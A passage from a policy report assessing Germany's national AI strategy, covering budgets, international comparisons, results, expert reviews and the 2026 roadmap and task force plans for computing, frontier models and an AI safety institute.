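Budget cuts came too late to explain the low spending up to May 2023. In August 2023 the KI Bundesverband objected to "significant" cuts in AI spending in the draft budget for 2024. In February 2024 the government put AI's share of the federal budget at 0.19 per cent for 2023 and 0.18 per cent for 2024. The 2024 figure covered only money that ministries had already committed, so the actual share may have been higher. Tight budgets could still limit new projects. In a feasibility study for the economics ministry, the KI Bundesverband had proposed a computing infrastructure for large AI models. The government rejected the plan as unsuitable and said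 it had no money in the budget for it.

Simpler applications and faster selection would have helped the ministries spend the €3.5 billion sooner, but only parliament could have added the remaining €1.5 billion.

### Comparisons with other countries

Some critics thought €5 billion would be too little even if it were all spent. In the preface to its question, the AfD cited figures for private investment in AI in 2022 from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics. Investors put $47.3 billion into AI in the United States, $13.4 billion in China, $4.3 billion in Britain and $2.3 billion in Germany. Germany's total was lower than those of Israel and South Korea, which both have smaller economies.

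In September 2023 a group of Humboldt professors, whom the strategy had helped to bring to Germany, met in Aachen. Their joint declaration also called for more investment in AI, so that Germany would remain technologically independent. According to the AfD, one of the professors later demanded a tenfold increase in an interview with the newspaper *Die Welt*. He also said that the government had not yet responded to the group's offer of advice.

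The baseline for this increase is unclear. If it is average federal AI spending in 2022 and 2023, the increase would mean about €7.7 billion a year, more than the government had announced for the strategy's entire period.

The AfD asked the government whether it agreed. The government replied that it had evaluated the declaration and had since contacted the professors, and that it saw "great congruence" with measures already under way. It neither accepted nor rejected the tenfold increase, but argued that Germany and Europe were in a very good position because Germany ranked among the top five countries for AI publications and was strong in robotics and medicine. This is evidence of good research, but the professors were worried about dependence on foreign technology, which good research doesn't rule out, because a country can publish a great deal while its companies buy their AI systems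 abroad.

The figures for private investment support part of the critics' case, because they indicate that German AI companies could raise far less capital than American ones. They do not show how much a government should spend. Even if the German government had spent the whole €5 billion in 2022, German public and private money together would have come to less than a fifth of private investment in the United States. Public money also pays for things investors rarely finance, such as basic research and university posts.

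In February 2024 the government told the AfD that it had no overall view of private AI investment in Germany, so it could not check how much business had contributed. That information would help show whether the strategy had achieved its promised "leverage effect" on business.

Comparing public budgets with each other is fairer in principle but difficult. The Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network that the government consults on AI, made an early attempt in *Staatliche Investitionen in KI*, which covered 15 countries. The platform compared Germany's €3 billion up to 2025 with plans that ran for one to seven years, and with some that had no known end date. Its US total was a rough estimate that drew on Pentagon spending on AI and similar fields, and it could not verify the figures for India.

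Comparisons of a single type of spending are more informative. The Stifterverband (2025), an association that promotes education and science, reported that the federal government gave the four AI service centres an average of €4.37 million a year each, or about €17.5 million in total. These centres give researchers and companies access to computing power. The Stifterverband noted that the EU's AI Factories, a comparable programme launched in 2024, had a much larger budget, and that the United States also spent far more on such data centres. The government acknowledged in February 2024 that German companies, especially smaller ones and start-ups, had too little computing capacity for large AI models. In May 2025 Bitkom (2025) made the same complaint and asked the next government to put more money into the strategy.

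## Results, assessments and the plans that followed

By mid-2024 the SPD, one of the governing parties, was pointing to 150 AI professorships and junior research groups, according to the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüsseltechnologie für Deutschlands Zukunft stärken* (2024), a committee report on a CDU/CSU motion. The 2018 strategy had promised at least 100 professorships.

The SPD's wording leaves open whether the 150 includes the junior groups, which are usually temporary teams led by younger researchers. If it does, there are fewer than 150 professorships. The SPD also did not say how many posts universities had filled, or how many existed only because of the strategy. The government had planned to take almost a third of its original 100 professorships from a general tenure-track programme. A better test would be to count the professorships with an AI focus again and compare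 the total with the 192 of February 2019. The CDU/CSU was already worried about what would happen when the grants ended, and asked the government to secure long-term funding, especially for the Humboldt professorships.

The target of at least 12 centres and application hubs is harder to check. The six centres the government counted in 2020 and the four AI service centres make ten, so two application hubs would bring the total to 12. But the service centres mainly supply computing power and advice, whereas the 2018 strategy promised a research network.

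### Computing power and the LEAM proposal

The government kept its main promise on computers for research. JUPITER, Europe's first exascale computer, opened in September 2025 in Jülich, one of the Gauss Centre's three sites. The EU helped pay for it, so it is only partly a national achievement.

In February 2024 the federal government told the AfD that public supercomputers were suitable for training large AI models. Researchers at the AI centres and in OpenGPT-X, a German language-model project, were already using them for this. Companies developing commercial products still lacked such capacity, and the government hoped to improve their access through the service centres.

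A year earlier, in January 2023, the KI Bundesverband had proposed a larger solution in *Large European AI Models* (LEAM), a feasibility study for a German computing infrastructure dedicated to AI. The association had an interest in the result because it represents companies that could have used the facility. The government rejected the proposal as unsuitable and unfunded, but did not explain why it was unsuitable.

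In its motion, the CDU/CSU also complained that applications for computing time took so long that projects were often out of date before they could start, and that AI had to compete with climate research for the same machines. It wanted separate resources for start-ups, smaller firms and open-source developers. The SPD replied that Germany also needed smaller centres and asked how the CDU/CSU would pay for its plans. In June 2024 the research committee recommended rejecting the motion, with the votes of all three governing parties.

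### AI in firms

The strategy's effect on companies is the hardest result to judge, because AI use has risen quickly for other reasons. In the Federal Statistical Office's survey of firms with at least ten employees, 11 per cent used AI in 2021, 12 per cent in 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and about a quarter in 2025. The 6 per cent that the economics ministry reported for 2019 came from a different survey and does not belong to this series.

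The timing makes it hard to credit the strategy for the increase. The share hardly moved between 2021 and 2023, although the ministries had offered trainers, advice centres and innovation competitions for years. It jumped after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and similar tools became cheap and easy to use. Firms could then try AI without hiring specialists or joining a publicly funded project.

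Across the EU, the share of firms using AI rose from 8 per cent in 2023 to 13.5 per cent in 2024, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. That increase of about 70 per cent was almost the same as Germany's. If the strategy had had a large effect specific to Germany, growth there should have been faster. The comparison does not rule out an effect, since other EU countries also had AI strategies and Germany started from a higher level. Advice and training may also have helped some firms use the new tools sooner or better.

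Smaller firms, the strategy's main target in business, still use AI less than large ones. In 2024, 48 per cent of German firms with at least 250 employees used AI, but only 17 per cent of those with 10 to 49.

### Assessments by the OECD, EFI and Bitkom

The government commissioned a review of German AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares its members' policies. The resulting report, *OECD-Bericht zu Künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland* (OECD, 2024), compared Germany with other countries, discussed progress in carrying out the strategy and made recommendations for the coming years. It drew on statistics and interviews with a wide range of people and organisations in Germany. Most chapters follow the strategy's fields, such as research, transfer to business and the world of work. The OECD added a chapter on infrastructure and shorter studies of AI in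 public administration, sustainability and health care.

Government and opposition politicians both used the review to support their case. In the June 2024 committee debate, the governing SPD said that the OECD had rated German AI research and development as very good, and its coalition partner, the FDP, said that the OECD had confirmed Germany's good starting position. The opposition CDU/CSU quoted the OECD as calling the 2018 strategy a good foundation, but stressed that the government now had to develop it further. These readings are compatible, since a country with good research and a sound first strategy can still need a new one.

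The review is limited evidence of what the strategy achieved. The government commissioned this assessment of its own strategy and also financed the OECD research programme on AI and work that the review drew on. That does not make the findings wrong, but the method is a bigger limitation. International indicators can show where Germany stands, and interviews can show what people think of a measure, but neither shows where Germany would stand without the strategy.

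The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the federal government, was more critical two years later. In its annual report, EFI (2026) found German AI weaker in development and application than in research. The report described AI as a chain of dependent parts, in which computing centres need hardware, software and energy, and developers need data and practical knowledge to train general models and adapt them to particular uses.

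EFI also put the EU level with the United States in AI publications. The government had cited this strength in 2024 to defend its record, but EFI called for a European AI strategy and more support for using AI across the economy.

Public administration had problems that an AI programme alone could not solve. In its *Länder-Kurzberichte 2025* (2025), the European Commission found Germany behind in digital public services and basic digital skills. The SPD had argued in the committee that the state should finish digitalising its offices before introducing AI there on a large scale.

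In *Deutschland zum KI-Hotspot machen* (2025), the industry association Bitkom called for an updated strategy with measurable goals and central coordination. It also wanted the government to add a strategy for the use of AI, combine its funding programmes and give developers better access to training data. It had already criticised the lack of clear targets in 2020. Bitkom's members sell digital technology and would benefit from more public money and lighter regulation, but EFI's separate finding on application makes the request for a strategy on use more persuasive.

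### The revision that stayed pending

The coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP, which governed from December 2021, intended to develop the whole strategy further. The research ministry went ahead on its own with an AI action plan, announced in August 2023 and presented that November. It described the plan as an advance contribution to a joint revision with the other ministries.

Four months later the federal government had still not revised the strategy. When the CDU/CSU asked for a timetable, milestones and priorities, the government referred to an earlier answer. It listed the occasions when the ministries had discussed the strategy since August 2022, including two cabinet retreats, five workshops in July 2023 and several meetings of state secretaries, the officials directly below ministers. The CDU/CSU also asked whether the labour, economics and digital ministries were preparing their own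 action plans. The government replied only that the three lead ministries were working together on implementation and "any readjustments", and that the OECD review was under way.

In the June 2024 debate, the Greens were unusually critical of a programme their own government was running. They said that the old strategy had some good points, but that only half of the €5 billion had gone into it. The SPD stressed growth, saying that AI investment had more than quadrupled, from €85 million in 2020 to over €400 million in 2023. The €85 million matches the research ministry's AI spending in 2020, but the ministry adopted a broader method of counting with the 2023 action plan, so part of the increase probably comes from the change in method.

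The coalition collapsed in November 2024. Bitkom asked for an update in May 2025, as a new government of CDU/CSU and SPD under Friedrich Merz was taking over.

### The Hightech Agenda roadmap of May 2026

The Merz government included AI in its Hightech Agenda Deutschland, a programme for research and key technologies. The agenda's AI roadmap, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), set four goals: more economic value from AI, better computing and data capacity, a central role in the next generation of AI, and more use of AI in health care. It listed a target year and the responsible ministries and partners for each milestone.

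This addresses much of the criticism that the Greens, the FDP and Bitkom made of the earlier documents. The table compares some of the targets.

| Subject | 2018 strategy and 2020 update | Roadmap of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in smaller firms | At least 1,000 firms contacted a year, no target for use | Over 50% of small and medium-sized manufacturers using AI in core processes by 2029 |
| Start-ups | "Considerable increase" in companies founded out of research institutes | 4,000 AI start-ups by 2030, four times the 2025 number |
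| Transfer to business | At least 12 centres and hubs, no date | At least 100 model projects by 2028 |
| Computing power | Expansion of the Gauss Centre to exascale | New computers in Munich and Stuttgart by 2027, at least four times the AI and high-performance capacity by 2030 |
| Federal money | €3 billion, later €5 billion, up to 2025 | Subject to available budget funds |

The most important change is in the targets for firms. In 2018 the government set a target for the number of contacts with firms, which a ministry can reach by sending out enough trainers. Now it wants a certain share of firms to use AI in their main work, which depends on whether the technology is useful to them. The new target measures results better, but the government has less control over whether it is met, and cheaper or better AI could help meet it without any new policy.

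Some milestones remain vague. The government wants a "substantial" increase in the number of German AI products and in the use of AI in public services, but gives no figure for either. It also wants Germany to generate 10 per cent of its economic output with AI by 2030. None of the eight milestones under this goal measures that share, which will be hard to define once almost every company uses some AI. The Hightech Agenda Deutschland describes its indicators as starting points and first examples, to be developed during implementation.

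The roadmap's funding is also less certain than the table's dates might suggest, because all federal measures depend on the budget and on the federal government's constitutional power to pay for them. The 2026 roadmap announced more measurable results than the 2018 and 2020 plans, but no comparably large sum.

The government is now pursuing a computing goal close to LEAM's. It wants an EU "AI gigafactory", a very large computing centre for AI, to open in Germany by 2028 and serve companies, researchers and public authorities. It also wants industry to be able to use the new supercomputers commercially.

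### The task force and "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030"

Weeks after the roadmap, the Federal Chancellery set up an AI task force. According to *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Taskforce* (2026), its first job was to list all the government's current AI measures. This suggests that the government still lacked an overview almost eight years after its first strategy. The ministries had met regularly during that time, but the FDP and the KI Bundesverband had long complained that the ministries' programmes were scattered.

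The task force began work on 2 July 2026 under Markus Richter, a state secretary, according to *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (Hesse, 2026). Its report, *KI-Nation Deutschland 2030*, appeared at the government's Digital Summit in Berlin in early November. It contains 18 key measures with measurable goals, covering the use of AI in business and administration, computing infrastructure, access to the most advanced models, skilled workers, and safe use and participation in society. State secretaries are to meet at least every three months, and the government plans to monitor progress and adjust the measures where necessary.

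The government's aim has also changed since 2018, when it wanted to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI. It now wants Germany to become a "sovereign AI nation" by 2030 and to narrow the gap with the United States and China, according to *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026). "Sovereign" mainly means depending less on foreign technology. The government has now set a deadline and, by aiming to narrow the gap, conceded that Germany is behind.

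The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a non-profit group that campaigns for digital rights, made the most detailed criticism in *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026). In it, Jasmin Ehbauer and Joris Leander Kanowski argued that the ministries had relabelled many existing plans as AI policy, including European funding programmes, shared data spaces, the data centre strategy, easier immigration for skilled workers and the implementation of EU cybersecurity laws. They found that the new projects still lacked money or legal force. They also noted that only ministries had sat on the task force, and that the target year falls after the current parliamentary term ends. The government that presented the plan may therefore not have to answer for its result.

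They were most puzzled that the ministries hardly discussed the EU's AI Act, its Digital Markets Act or its planned law on cloud computing and AI, all of which could influence how Germans use the technology.

The government expects the next year and a half to decide whether Germany keeps up, according to dpa-AFX's *'Zeitfenster schließt sich bald'* (2026). Menzel (2026), in *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag*, described the result as the first joint roadmap, with an emphasis on bringing AI into wide use. At the summit, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, contrasted a "Team Yes" with a "Team No". He argued that Germany can secure prosperity, sovereignty and its own values only if it masters AI, so it must speed up now to have a chance of dealing with everything else later.

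A plan can relabel existing measures and also coordinate them better. A common list with indicators and quarterly meetings, which the earlier strategy lacked, can make old plans more effective. But it does not add computers, staff or money, so it looks like a modest response if the situation is as urgent as the government believes.

Others objected to the tone of the summit. *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (Menhard, 2026) reports that Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, welcomed central political direction on AI but saw no positive vision of how the technology could serve society. Kai Dittmann of the civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte wanted more attention to questions such as whether people can reach public offices online and whether their privacy is safe when they do. The 2018 strategy had made responsible use of AI and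 its integration into society two of its three equal goals. Ehbauer and Kanowski found that society still formed the official framework in 2026 but hardly appeared among the measures.

### From weak AI to the most capable models

In 2018 the ministries limited the strategy to "weak" AI. By 2026 the government was planning for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems available. Under its Hightech Agenda roadmap, the government wants access to a powerful general model in Germany by 2027, at least three European frontier laboratories by 2028, and a leading model developed in Germany, or in Europe with German participation, by 2030.

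The task force's plan is more cautious about what Germany can build itself. Ehbauer and Kanowski describe four parallel approaches:

- secure access to the world's best models, which in practice means continuing to rely on American companies
- models from European companies and partner countries as a fallback
- specialised models for industries where German firms have exclusive data and expertise
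- research into new kinds of AI and chips that might overtake today's technology

The approach is realistic given how much American and Chinese companies are spending, but it risks giving the first option most of the attention. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie warned that the three European parts could end up disguising continued dependence, and said the funding would show how serious the government was.

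Concern about safety also grew. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), published in June, called for a German institute for AI security. It argued that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, affected national security, and that the federal government did not know in enough detail what such models can do. A month later, Bitkom's *AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026) asked the government to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. This is essentially the "strong" AI that the ministries had set aside in 2018. The association considered it plausible, but not certain, that AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

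The roadmap offers little on this point. The government proposes to judge its planned frontier model by publication, size and benchmark results, with no indicator for safety. Its main institutional answer is a national AI safety institute, which it had announced before the Digital Summit. In the task force's report, the ministries jointly confirmed that they want to expand the institute. Ehbauer and Kanowski noted that this joint confirmation was new. They think it matters that the institute becomes more than a name and a few posts nominally pooled at the Federal Office for Information Security.
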